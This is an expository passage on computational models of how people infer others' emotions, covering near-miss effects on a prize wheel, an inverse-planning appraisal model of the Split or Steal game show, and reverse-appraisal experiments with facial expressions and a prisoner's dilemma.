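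Suppose the pointer stops in Maya's $60 sector, 1% of the sector's width away from $100. Her predicted happiness is then lower than if it had stopped in the centre by 40 × (1/0.01 − 1/0.5) × 0.0000332, or 0.13 points. That drop is about 5% of what winning the $100 would have added, and it equals the effect of losing about $2. A near miss this close is rare. At 5% of the sector's width from the edge, the drop equals the effect of losing only about 40 cents. These figures depend on the choice of formula, and the researchers found that exponential and logarithmic versions performed about as well as the reciprocal.

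The paper on near misses defines the difference as this prize minus the next, which with a negative slope would make narrowly missing $100 pleasant. The researchers' worked example comes out as a loss only if the difference is the next prize minus this one, which is the definition used here. Readers can check the sign in Ong's online repository, *affCog*, which holds the data and code for the four 2015 experiments. The researchers also found no difference between narrowly missing a better prize and narrowly avoiding a worse one, although they may have had too little data to detect one.

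### Feelings before the result is known

The wheel experiments cover only feelings after the result, when people compare the prize with what they expected. Demircioglu, Dawson and Johnson (2024), in *Intuitive Theories of Cognition on Affect and Risk Preferences*, studied how people judge feelings during the wait. They asked 145 observers about people who had received $1,000 to invest in a contract that might pay out in a month. Some of these investors were optimistic and others pessimistic; some couldn't stop thinking about the investment and others almost never thought about it. The observers rated how excited and how anxious each investor felt during the month.

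On average, observers expected optimists to be more excited and less anxious than pessimists, and people who kept thinking about the investment to be more excited and more anxious. They disagreed about whether dwelling on the investment made people feel better overall, which the researchers measured by subtracting anxiety from excitement. 45% of observers thought that it made both optimists and pessimists feel worse, while 32% thought that it made optimists feel better and pessimists worse, as if each were savouring or dreading what they imagined. A second study with 229 observers, which replaced thinking with constantly checking an app, found the same two main groups, at 50% and 21%. The researchers had also disagreed beforehand. Two of the three expected attention to help optimists, and the third insisted that it always led to misery.

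The split matters for any model of a single typical observer. The wheel model allows each observer to rate higher or lower overall, but gives everyone the same slopes. If observers hold different theories, slopes fitted to all of them together may describe few individuals well. The sizes of the groups are less certain than their existence, because Demircioglu and colleagues sorted people by whether a difference between two ratings was positive or negative, and someone with a difference close to zero could have ended up in either group by chance.

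These results also involve how much a person thinks about the gamble, which the simplest formula of belief-desire theory leaves out. If hope is belief multiplied by desire, Maya hopes just as much whether she thinks about the wheel all month or forgets it. Most observers seem to believe that thinking about it makes a difference.

### What a gamble leaves out

The wheel equation uses the amount won as a stand-in for what the outcome is worth to the target, which works only because the experiment gives everyone the same goal. A $60 prize means more to someone who is $60 short on rent, but the equation has no variable for that. Houlihan and colleagues call the model groundbreaking but point out that its players don't make decisions or interact, and that it predicts the same feelings for all players who get the same outcome.

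People predict different emotions for different targets, even when the gamble is the same. Ong, Goodman and Zaki (2018), in *Happier Than Thou*, repeated the first experiment with 98 people and asked another 102 to imagine spinning the wheel themselves. For a prize equal to the wheel's average payout, the first group rated a stranger 0.31 points less happy than the second group rated themselves. The first group's ratings also depended more on the prediction error. In a follow-up study, participants attributed less positive and more negative emotion to people unlike themselves than to people like them. The equation for an observer's judgments therefore needs different coefficients for different targets, and the 2015 slopes describe what people expect of a stick figure they know nothing about.

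These features are hard to obtain outside the game. In their 2018 review, Ong and colleagues called extracting such features from ordinary scenes and descriptions an unsolved technical problem. They added that appraisal theories of people's own emotions did not yet include "closeness".

Leaving out the player's choices matters most for the social emotions. Suppose Maya turned down a guaranteed $80 to spin, and the wheel stopped on $60. The equation gives her the same happiness as a player who had the same spin but never had the offer, and it can't represent her regret about gambling. It would also predict the same happiness if her $60 had been taken from a friend.

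## Predicting feelings from choices in a game between two people

Unlike the wheel, the final game of the British game show *Golden Balls* involves a decision and an opponent. Two contestants compete for a pot of money, and each secretly chooses to "Split" or "Steal". Suppose Maya plays against Leo, a contestant she met that day, for a $100 pot while Tom watches.

| Maya | Leo | Maya gets | Leo gets |
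|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | $50 | $50 |
| Splits | Steals | $0 | $100 |
| Steals | Splits | $100 | $0 |
| Steals | Steals | $0 | $0 |

The contestants talk and then choose in front of a studio audience and television cameras, and they usually promise to split. Maya can never make more money by splitting than by stealing. If Leo splits, stealing doubles her winnings, and if he steals, she gets nothing either way. Real contestants still split about half the time, so they presumably care about something besides the money.

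The players' motives also affect how they feel afterwards. Suppose Maya steals, Leo splits, and she takes all $100. If she wanted the money and doesn't mind leaving him with nothing, Tom should expect delight. If she stole only because she was sure Leo would steal and hated the thought of being cheated, Tom should expect guilt, because she has just learned that he kept his promise. Her envy depends on how much she minds ending up with less than Leo, and her gratitude on what she thinks he gave up for her. Tom can't see her motives, but her choice is evidence about them.

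The 2023 model of Houlihan and colleagues formalises this reasoning in three stages. It infers a player's wants and beliefs from their choice, derives appraisals from those wants and beliefs, and predicts 20 emotions from the appraisals. *A Generative Model of People's Intuitive Theory of Emotions* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presented an early version for the same kind of game.

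### What the players want

The players' motives come from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people care about fairness as well as money. Their theory describes two kinds of *inequity aversion*: a dislike of getting less than the other person (disadvantageous) and a dislike of getting more (advantageous). In the model, an outcome is worth

utility = w₁ × v(money won − money expected) − w₂ × v(amount ahead) − w₃ × v(amount behind)

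The three weights run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the player cares about money, not coming out ahead and not coming out behind. If Maya steals and Leo splits, she is ahead by the whole pot; if she splits and he steals, she is behind by the whole pot. The function v keeps the sign of an amount and takes the logarithm of its size plus one, so a $100,000 pot counts only about 2.5 times as much as a $100 pot. "Money expected" is what the player hoped to win before learning the size of the pot. The model sets this at about $1,000, so going home with nothing counts as a loss.

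Maya doesn't know what Leo will do, so she weights each outcome by her belief that he will split. She then chooses by the same noisy rule as the walkers in the maze model:

P(choice) ∝ exp(λ × expected utility of the choice)

A simplified version measures utility in plain dollars, leaves out the expected money, and assumes Maya is 80% sure that Leo will split. Because the utilities are now large numbers, the noise parameter λ is set to 0.05 (Houlihan and colleagues use 2 on their logarithmic scale). Tom considers two types of player. The money-only type has w₁ = 1 and no other concerns. The fair-minded type also has w₂ = 1, so her discomfort at getting more than Leo lowers her utility by a dollar for every extra dollar she gets.

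| Type | Expected utility of splitting | Expected utility of stealing | Probability of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-only | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.12 |
| Fair-minded | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.8 × (100 − 100) = 0 | 0.88 |

In both rows the options differ by 40. Multiplying this by 0.05 gives 2, so the better option is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If Tom started out thinking the two types equally common, then by Bayes' rule he is 88% sure that Maya is fair-minded if she splits, or that she is the money-only type if she steals.

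Maya's choice can also reveal what she expected Leo to do. A third type of player dislikes coming out behind as much as coming out ahead (w₃ = 1 as well). If Maya is this type and is 80% sure that Leo will split, splitting is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 and stealing is worth 0, so she splits with probability 0.73. If she is only 20% sure, splitting is worth −70 and she splits with probability 0.03. If Tom knows Maya is this type and initially considers both beliefs equally likely, seeing her split makes him 96% sure that she expected Leo to split.

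### What the audience will think

Maya is on television, so she also has reason to care what viewers make of her choice. A modeller could attach a fixed amount of shame to stealing, but would have to pick a new amount for every situation. Houlihan and colleagues instead let each simulated player run the inference on herself. She works out what an onlooker would conclude about her three weights if she split and if she stole, and values each conclusion according to how much she cares about her image:

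reputation utility = −r₁ × v(pot × inferred w₁) + r₂ × v(pot × inferred w₂) + r₃ × v(pot × inferred w₃)

The weights r₁, r₂ and r₃ measure how much she wants not to seem greedy, to seem considerate, and to seem like someone who won't let others take advantage of her. The model multiplies by the pot because a choice reveals more about someone when more is at stake.

In the simplified game, an onlooker will put Maya's w₂ at 0.88 on average after seeing her split and at 0.12 after seeing her steal. Suppose the money-only Maya has an r₂ of 0.5. Splitting now brings her an extra 0.5 × 100 × 0.88 = 44 and stealing an extra 6, for totals of 84 and 86. Her probability of splitting rises from 0.12 to 0.48, though she cares no more about Leo than before. If Tom allows for this motive, he learns less from a split. If he considers only the fair-minded Maya, who doesn't care about her image, and this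 image-conscious one, a split makes him only 65% sure that she is fair-minded.

To test this stage separately, Houlihan and colleagues showed observers a player's choice and the size of the pot and asked them to rate the player's motives and expectations. Observers thought that players who split cared less about money and about not coming out behind, and more about not coming out ahead, than players who stole. They also thought splitters cared more about seeming considerate, and stealers about seeming competitive. The model's inferences shifted in the same directions. Some of the agreement is built in, because the model's priors are the observers' own ratings averaged over both choices, so only the shift from one choice to the other tests the model.

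### Nineteen appraisals

When Leo reveals his ball, the model uses five kinds of calculation to appraise the outcome, based on the wants and beliefs it has inferred for Maya.

| Appraisal | What it measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved utility | What the outcome is worth to her | 6 |
| Prediction error | Achieved utility minus the utility she expected from her choice | 3 |
| Counterfactual on the other's choice | How much better she would have done if Leo had chosen differently, times her earlier belief that he would | 3 |
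| Counterfactual on her own choice | How much better she would have done by choosing differently, times the probability that she would have, had she known Leo's choice | 6 |
| Unexpectedness | How far Leo's choice departed from her belief, scaled by the pot | 1 |

The model computes achieved utility and the counterfactual on Maya's own choice for all six of her concerns, three about the outcome and three about reputation. It computes the other two comparisons only for the outcome concerns, because in the model Maya's reputation depends only on her own choice, so Leo can't change it or surprise her about it.

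Suppose Maya splits and Leo steals. In the simplified game, and without the further compression that the full model applies to large values, her appraisals are:

| Appraisal | Money | Coming out behind (if w₃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved utility | 0 | −100 |
| Prediction error | 0 − 40 = −40 | −100 − (−20) = −80 |
| If Leo had split | 0.8 × (50 − 0) = 40 | 0.8 × (0 + 100) = 80 |
| If she had stolen | 0 | 0.99 × (0 + 100) ≈ 99 |

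Unexpectedness is 100 × 0.8 = 80. The money column is the same for the money-only and fair-minded types, because neither minds coming out behind and someone who loses the whole pot can't feel bad about being ahead. Tom's inference that Maya is probably fair-minded therefore shouldn't change his predictions here. The right column shows how she differs from someone who hates being exploited. For that person, the thought that she could have avoided coming out behind by stealing counts almost as much as coming out behind, because she almost certainly would have stolen if she had known Leo's choice.

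The first two types differ when Maya steals and Leo splits. Both types get 100 in money, but the fair-minded type also gets −100 for coming out ahead. Her counterfactual is 0.92 × 100 = 92, because she would very probably have split too if she had known that Leo would split.

### From appraisals to emotion words

Houlihan and colleagues learned how appraisals relate to emotions from the judgments of 554 observers. Each observer watched a video of two contestants negotiating, then judged eight games. For each game, they saw the pot ($2 to $207,365), both players' choices and a photograph of one player taken before the reveal. They then rated how strongly that player would feel each of 20 emotions, including devastation, envy, guilt, relief, gratitude and joy. The list leaves out hope and fear, which concern future events.

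The prediction for each emotion uses a weighted sum of the 19 appraisals, each measured in standard deviations. The model multiplies the sum by 0.4, adds a constant for that emotion and applies a logistic function to get a value between 0 and 1. With 20 emotions, there are 380 weights to estimate. To remove most of the weak ones, Houlihan and colleagues penalised the size of every weight, which pushed about half of them to zero. One appraisal, the achieved utility of coming out behind, has no weight for any emotion. The model relies instead on whether the player expected to come out behind and could have avoided it.

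Gratitude has eight non-zero weights:

| Appraisal | Weight | Predicted gratitude rises when |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation for being considerate | 8.0 | She wants to seem considerate, and her choice makes her seem so |
| Reputation for being competitive | −7.0 | She cares little about seeming competitive, or her choice doesn't make her seem so |
| Money achieved | 5.9 | She values money and wins more of it |
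| Prediction error for money | 4.3 | She wins more than she expected |
| Unexpectedness of the other's choice | −4.2 | Leo does what she expected |
| Reputation for not being greedy, had she chosen otherwise | 3.4 | The other choice would have made her seem less greedy |
| Money, had Leo chosen otherwise | −1.3 | Leo could have stopped her winning but didn't |
| Coming out behind, had Leo chosen otherwise | −1.0 | Leo could have left her behind but didn't |

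A weight of 5.9 is large enough that, if the other appraisals stayed the same, one standard deviation more of achieved money would raise predicted gratitude from 0.2 to about 0.73. The two largest weights concern reputation, and both raise predicted gratitude for players who split relative to players who stole. So, like the observers, the model predicts more gratitude when Maya and Leo split the pot than when she steals it all from him.

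Some of the weights are harder to explain. For example, unexpectedness has a negative weight for gratitude, although most people would expect unexpected kindness to increase it. This may be because players who split usually expect the other player to split too, so the most surprised players are those who trusted someone and got nothing. The appraisals are also correlated, so the data determine their combined effect more precisely than any single weight.

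### How closely the predictions match

To test the weights, Houlihan and colleagues recruited another 1,512 observers and showed them 20 players with short descriptions, such as "Software engineer at Google" or "City council member, about to start campaigning for State Senate". Each observer also rated the 20 emotions for eight games. The emotion weights came only from the first group, who had seen no descriptions. Houlihan and colleagues used the described players to help set the strength of the penalty, but always made predictions for players they had left out of that step.

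They measured the fit with Lin's *concordance correlation coefficient*. An ordinary correlation is perfect whenever two sets of numbers rise and fall together, even if one set is much too high. Concordance also penalises differences in average and in spread:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of predictions + variance of ratings + (difference in means)²)

If observers rate a player's joy in three games at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a model predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.57. A concordance of 1 means every prediction equals its rating.

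The full model's concordance with the observers was 0.854. To find out which parts of the model mattered, Houlihan and colleagues ran *lesion tests*, in which they disabled one component at a time, refitted the rest and measured how much worse the predictions became.

The first lesion removed inverse planning. The model still calculated appraisals from what each player did, but it used the average player's wants and beliefs instead of inferring them from the player's choice. Concordance fell to 0.762, with the biggest losses for envy, surprise, relief, gratitude, pride and joy. The second lesion removed all social motives from the appraisals, leaving only the money won and its prediction error. Concordance fell to 0.663, and the model could hardly predict envy, guilt, gratitude or respect.

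It also did poorly on joy, which the model of the spinning wheel had predicted well from money. Observers expected more joy from a player who won $12,000 by splitting than from one who won $6,000 by splitting. But for a given pot, they expected about as much joy from a player who split and took half as from one who stole and took all. A model based only on money would predict more joy for the player who stole.

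These results are stronger evidence for including social motives than for inverse planning. A version that leaves out players' reasons for their choices still scores 0.762, because most of the variation in the ratings comes from the outcomes. People expect little joy from a player who has lost everything, whatever her motives. The overall score could therefore be high even if the model captured little of how players differ.

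### Predicting differences between players

In a harder test, Houlihan and colleagues checked whether the model could predict how observers' expectations change when they learn who the player is. For each described player, they averaged the ratings of each emotion in each of the four outcomes and subtracted the corresponding rating for players without descriptions. They did the same with the model's predictions and compared the two sets of differences. A table of the average emotions for each outcome would fail this test because it would predict the same feelings for every player.

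| Version | Concordance with emotion ratings | Concordance with differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Without social motives | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The lesioned versions failed almost completely, even though Houlihan and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength for this test in all three versions. For the comparison with the emotion ratings, they retuned the lesioned versions but not the full model. The full model captured less than half of what a perfect prediction would, partly because observers often disagreed about how a description should change their expectations. It did better for players whose descriptions had reliable effects.

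For example, observers thought the software engineer cared more than the city council member about not coming out behind, even when both players had split. The model had learned that envy increases when a player comes out further behind than she expected, or when she would not have come out behind had the other player chosen differently. It therefore predicted more envy for the engineer than for the council member when the opponent stole, and so did the observers who rated emotions.

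However, the model's information about what the engineer cares about came from a separate group of 181 observers. They rated each described player's motives and expectations after seeing whether the player had split or stolen, giving about 36 ratings for each player and choice. Houlihan and colleagues used those ratings as the model's priors for that player. The test therefore shows that the model can infer feelings from motives in roughly the way observers do. It doesn't explain how people infer from the label "software engineer" that a player dislikes being exploited, which depends on stereotypes.

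Houlihan and colleagues chose short descriptions to evoke stereotypes, which a model of observers has to include. But a system that used the same priors to judge real people would reproduce observers' prejudices along with their reasoning.

Houlihan and colleagues excluded people who failed attention and comprehension questions, such as which word was closest to "contempt". They kept 554 of 998 people in the training group, 1,512 of 2,420 in the test group and 181 of the 413 who rated motives. The model therefore describes attentive observers who understood a fairly long set of instructions, and less careful observers might rely on simpler rules.

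### Do the weights mean anything outside the game?

The last stage of the model has 380 fitted weights, so it could be matching patterns peculiar to the game. For example, one of the largest weights for disappointment, 7.3, is on the prediction error for coming out ahead. Taken literally, this means a player is disappointed when she has less unfair advantage to feel bad about than she expected. In this game, that prediction error is positive only when both players steal, so the weight probably helps the model identify mutual stealing. In another setting, someone who expected to take more than her share and didn't might well be relieved.

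Houlihan and colleagues argue for learning the weights because hand-written definitions would limit the model to emotions that theorists have already defined. They add that the learned patterns can be inspected and that many agree with existing theories. They also point out that each emotion has its own pattern, which suggests that observers treat the 20 as distinct concepts. This last argument is weaker than the others, since 19 weights estimated from noisy ratings would rarely be identical even for two words with the same meaning.

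They accept that the game limits what the model can learn, for example about surprise. Observers thought nearly every outcome of the show was surprising, so their ratings varied little and gave the model little to learn from. The variation that remained made some sense, since observers expected the most surprise from players who split and lost everything, and the model links surprise to coming out further behind than expected. Without inverse planning, the model couldn't predict surprise at all. But the weight on the unexpectedness of the other player's choice, which should matter most for surprise according to the belief-desire theory, is slightly negative (−1.3). To learn the right concept of surprise, the model would need games in which some outcomes are unsurprising.

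Houlihan and colleagues tested their model against versions of itself with parts removed, but it would also help to test it against a simple regression from the ratings of players' motives to the ratings of their emotions. The regression would use the same information about the engineer and the council member without calculating any expectations or counterfactuals. If it predicted the differences between players as well as the model does, the case for the appraisals would be much weaker. The researchers considered predicting emotions directly from the players' choices and winnings, but objected that this wouldn't explain why those features matter. That is a good reason to prefer the structured model in a tie, but it doesn't show that the two would predict equally well.

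### Extending the model

In *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024) applied the model, without retraining it, to a new task in the same game, predicting how people would change the game to make a player feel a chosen emotion. The version with social motives again did much better than the version with money alone. The researchers note that a less structured predictor of emotions could in theory have produced the same results, because their method used only the model's final predictions.

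*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* turned *Split or Steal* into a set of written stories, including versions about a business deal and a relationship. Those stories tested language models, and the correct answers came from appraisal theory instead of human ratings, so they don't show whether the weights learned from the game show would predict what people expect a betrayed business partner to feel.

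Other researchers have concentrated on the first stage, inferring what people want. A single choice in Split or Steal is ambiguous, because Maya may steal out of greed or because she fears Leo will steal. In the experiments of *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), participants watched someone choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money and predicted the next choice. The recipient had no choice to make, so fear of betrayal could not explain a selfish choice. Each choice also gave participants more evidence about the chooser's values.

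Outside the game show, a modeller also has to work out what the options were. When Maya shares a burrito with a colleague, nobody has listed her alternatives or the downsides of each. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose the actions that a pair of people in a short story could have taken, and to score each action for how far it satisfied their desires, how much effort it took and how much it exposed them to each other. An inverse-planning model then made the inferences from these actions and scores.

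Their model adds a social cost to the usual physical one. The discomfort of an action is

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

where *risk* is how much the action exposes two people to each other, *intimacy* runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for a very close one, and γ sets how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. Suppose that biting from the same burrito has a risk of 0.8 and γ is 1. For a couple with an intimacy of 0.9 the discomfort is 0.08, and for colleagues at 0.1 it is 0.72. If two people share a burrito when they could easily have fetched a knife, an observer can infer that they are close. If no knife was available and they were very hungry, the same bite is weaker evidence. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured people's inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships, including in stories left out when fitting it.

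This answers part of the objection that the 2023 model works only in a game with fixed rules, because it shows that inverse planning can handle ordinary situations. But the burrito model infers wants and relationships and doesn't predict feelings. To predict that Maya will be embarrassed when her colleague takes a bite, someone would still have to calculate appraisals for the story and learn how appraisals relate to embarrassment, using ratings of many situations besides one television game.

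## Inferring wants, expectations and unseen events from a reaction

Suppose Maya's company is deciding whether to post her to its Lisbon office, and Tom doesn't know whether she wants to go or what she expects to hear. An email tells her that she is going, and she smiles. To interpret the smile, Tom needs the same kind of forward model as before, which predicts feelings from wants, beliefs and outcomes, and Bayes' rule to infer what caused it. If he has also read the email, he can infer her wants and beliefs, which is called reverse appraisal. If he hasn't, he can use the smile to guess what the email says.

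### One reaction or two

Maya wants either to go to Lisbon or to stay, and she expects one or the other. Tom thinks the four combinations of want and expectation are equally likely. He also thinks she smiles with probability 0.9 at news she wanted and 0.1 at news she didn't. When she smiles at the email, he becomes 90% sure, by Bayes' rule, that she wanted Lisbon. He learns nothing about what she expected, because in this simple model the smile depends only on whether she got what she wanted.

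Suppose Tom also saw her frown while she was waiting for the email. She was reacting to the outcome she expected, so the frown suggests that she expected bad news. The frown alone doesn't show which news she would have thought bad. She might have wanted Lisbon and expected to stay, or wanted to stay and expected Lisbon, but her smile afterwards resolves this.

| What Maya wants and expects | Chance of a frown beforehand | Chance of a smile at the news | Product |
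|---|---|---|---|
| Wants Lisbon, expects Lisbon | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Wants Lisbon, expects to stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Wants to stay, expects Lisbon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Wants to stay, expects to stay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 1 and the priors are equal, so the last column also gives the posteriors. Tom is 81% sure that Maya wanted Lisbon and expected to stay. If she had smiled both times, he would be 81% sure that she had wanted Lisbon and expected it. Her belief was therefore probably false if her expression changed and true if it stayed the same.

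A single face could carry the same information if it showed surprise and Tom took that surprise into account. Experiments are needed to test whether observers do this.

### Why wants are easier to infer than beliefs

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, built a model with both reactions in it. A target's belief and desire cause her first reaction, to the outcome she expects. Together with the actual outcome, they also cause her second reaction. If she brought the outcome about herself, her belief and desire caused that action too. Run backwards, the model is

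P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

where B is the belief, D the desire, A the action, O the outcome, R₀ the first reaction and R₁ the second. If an observer doesn't see one of the reactions, or the target does nothing, the corresponding term drops out.

The researchers got these probabilities by asking groups of people online to rate, from 0 to 100, how plausible each combination of belief and desire was and how plausible each face was given that combination. They multiplied the ratings and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A separate group then saw the faces and judged the beliefs and desires. A good fit therefore means that this group's judgements follow, by Bayes' rule, from the other groups' ratings.

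In the story used in the first experiments, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route that her colleague John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. John then turns out to be alive or dead, which makes eight conditions. For each one, the researchers blended photographs of facial expressions so that Grace looked pleased if she got what she wanted, displeased if she didn't, and also surprised if she had expected the opposite outcome. An observer's answer counted as correct if it matched the combination used to make the face. Since Grace is fictional, the experiments can't show how accurately observers would judge a real person.

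In Experiment 1, 52 observers saw only Grace's reaction to the final outcome. They correctly inferred her desire in all eight conditions, but rated the right combination of desire and belief above the others in only two. In both, Grace got the outcome she wanted and expected. Even in these conditions, her face may have helped observers little in inferring her belief. When Grace wanted John dead, thought he was safe and looked happily surprised at his death, observers still favored the explanation that she had thought he was on the plane that crashed.

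The model's predictions correlated with these judgements at 0.954, and it also failed to infer Grace's beliefs. Its likelihoods came from 45 raters who also paid little attention to surprise. They expected her face to show whether she was pleased, but hardly distinguished between cases where she should and shouldn't look surprised. The surprise was visible, since people who rated the same faces without the story detected it about as well as other emotions. Wu and colleagues suggest that observers may treat surprise mixed with another emotion as a sign of stronger joy or dismay, and so learn little from it about beliefs.

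In Experiment 2a, 57 observers also saw Grace's face as she anticipated the outcome. If her belief was false, her expression changed from positive to negative or from negative to positive. Observers now rated the right combination highest in all eight conditions, and the model's correlation with their ratings was 0.953. Experiment 2b replaced the blends with unmixed expressions, including pure surprise. Its 55 observers were right in 11 of 12 conditions, and the correlation was 0.950.

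In the remaining condition, Grace wanted John to die and thought he was safe, so she looked unhappy beforehand and purely surprised when he died. Observers gave middling ratings to both combinations of desire and belief in which she had thought he was safe, and low ratings to the other two. They seem to have inferred her belief but missed her desire, which reverses the usual pattern, possibly because a purely surprised face doesn't show whether the news was good. However, observers succeeded when Grace wanted John to live and looked surprised at his death, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

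Under the model, an observer who knows the outcome can infer what the target wanted directly from a pleased or displeased face. To infer what she believed, the observer needs to see surprise, a change between two reactions, or something she did. Children also learn to infer wants from reactions before they learn to infer beliefs.

### When an action contradicts a face

In Experiments 3 and 4, Grace causes the outcome. While visiting a chemical factory, she finds an unlabelled container of white powder and puts some in John's coffee. The scenarios vary in whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, whether she wants John to live or die, and whether he lives or dies.

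Grace's action changes the inference. Suppose facial expressions are still 90% reliable, and she adds the powder with probability 0.9 if she expects it to lead to the outcome she wants and 0.1 if she doesn't. John lives, and she smiles.

| What Grace wants and believes | Posterior after the action and the smile | Posterior if she also frowned beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| John alive, powder is sugar | 0.81 | 0.45 |
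| John alive, powder is poison | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| John dead, powder is sugar | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| John dead, powder is poison | 0.09 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, Grace's action provides the evidence that Maya's earlier expression did. If Grace wants John alive and gave him the powder, she presumably thought it was sugar. In the last column, her frown suggests that she expected something bad, but her action suggests otherwise. With these numbers the two cancel exactly, so the observer learns only what she wanted. If the chance of her adding the powder against her own wishes were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the observer would be about 83% sure that she thought it was sugar, despite the frown.

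In Experiment 3, 49 observers saw only the character's final reaction. In the four conditions where her action suited her desires and beliefs, they identified both. In the other four, they identified the desire but preferred the wrong belief, the one that would explain her action. The model's correlation with observers' judgments was 0.985, its highest. The pattern was the same when a professional actor performed the reactions in six-second films, although the correlation fell to 0.908.

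In Experiment 4, 53 observers also saw Grace's earlier reaction. They again rated the right combination highest in all four conditions where her action made sense, but in only one where it didn't. In that condition, Grace wanted John to live, thought the powder was poison and saw him survive. The two reactions that had been enough for the plane crash were not enough here. The model's correlation was 0.950.

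These observers had good reason to doubt the right answer. To accept that Grace knowingly poisoned someone she wanted to live, they would have had to invent a cause the story didn't mention, such as someone threatening her with a gun. The model has no variable for such a threat either. Wu and colleagues point out that people sometimes act against their own wishes, under coercion, addiction or compulsion. An observer who assumes that actions are rational may then attribute to them a belief they never had. When Grace's action was sensible, though, the same assumption let observers identify her belief from a single facial expression.

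The researchers compared their model with three rivals. A model that ignored Grace's expressions correlated with observers' judgements at only 0.085 to 0.528 across the experiments. A model that ignored her action did fairly well, at 0.843 in Experiment 3 and 0.893 in Experiment 4, and was significantly worse than the full model only in Experiment 3. The third was a regression that predicted the judgements from the action, the outcome and the emotions visible in the face, with no causal model of Grace's mind. In conditions not used to fit it, its median correlation was 0.583, compared with 0.957 for the full model.

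The comparison with the regression is less decisive than it appears from the numbers, because the regression had to learn from 33 conditions at a time, whereas the full model used other people's ratings of how well each face fitted each combination of belief and desire. The full model's success shows that people's forward and backward judgements are consistent with each other. It is weaker evidence that people could not make the backward judgements by learned association.

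### What a partner's smile means

Grace's observers only had to judge her, but in a negotiation or a game people also have to decide how to respond to someone's reaction. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) studied this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

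If players interpret each other's expressions by reverse appraisal, the meaning of a smile should depend on what happened just before it. Players would infer that a partner who smiles after both cooperate likes cooperating, and that a partner who smiles after exploiting someone likes exploiting people.

In the first of five experiments, 40 people played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan, who defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. For half the participants, Ethan smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting them. For the other half, he showed regret after mutual cooperation and smiled after exploiting them. People cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first Ethan and 23.8% with the second, although both used the same strategy and the same two expressions. The sample was small and the difference only modestly significant,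 but the larger experiments that followed had consistent results.

The second experiment tested whether a facial expression affects people's expectations because of the appraisal behind it. The researchers asked 926 people online to imagine a particular outcome of the first round, and then showed them Ethan's reaction. He showed the emotion on his face, stated the matching appraisal in writing, did both, or did neither. For joy, the text was "I like this outcome", and for regret, "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it". People then rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate next.

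| What happened, and Ethan's reaction | Neither | Face | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

In three of the four rows, the written appraisal moved expectations in the same direction as the face, and by a similar amount. Showing people both added little, as one would expect if they carried the same information. In the remaining row, joy after exploitation made no difference. De Melo and colleagues consider several explanations, including that ratings were already about as low as people would go, and that people assume someone who has just profited from cheating them is pleased. In Bayesian terms, a smile that an observer already expected provides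 little evidence.

The fourth experiment, with 1,256 people, added anger and sadness and covered all four outcomes of the game. The face had no significant effect on expected cooperation when averaged over outcomes, but it did have an effect that depended on what had just happened. The researchers also asked participants how much Ethan thought the outcome helped his goals, and whether he blamed himself or the participant. They then estimated how much of each face's effect these perceived appraisals accounted for. When participants had exploited Ethan and he looked angry, the appraisals accounted for a drop of 0.84 points in expected cooperation, 0.56 of which was due to the impression that he blamed them.

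Estimates like these are correlational, so the fifth experiment gave 426 new people written appraisals in place of Ethan's expressions. The pattern of expected cooperation did not differ significantly from the one the faces had produced. A third experiment had applied the same statistical method to people's actual choices. The effects of joy and regret after mutual cooperation were mediated by how much Ethan seemed to like the outcome, and the effect of regret after exploitation was mediated by how much he seemed to blame himself. However, those participants had answered questions about Ethan's appraisals just before choosing, which may have prompted them to use appraisals.

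A partner's expression could also work by changing the observer's own feelings. People may catch a partner's mood, or a partner's anger may make them see the situation differently. Simple contagion doesn't fit the first experiment, in which the same smile had opposite effects. But the five experiments did not measure participants' feelings, so they can't show how much feelings contributed. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* measured players' feelings in a repeated game with the same kinds of expressive characters. The characters' expressions strongly affected how players said they felt, while players' decisions depended strongly on the characters' earlier moves. This counts against a simple account in which a partner's expression changes the observer's mood and the mood then drives the choice. It also suggests that in a long game, a partner's earlier moves may matter more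 than their expressions.

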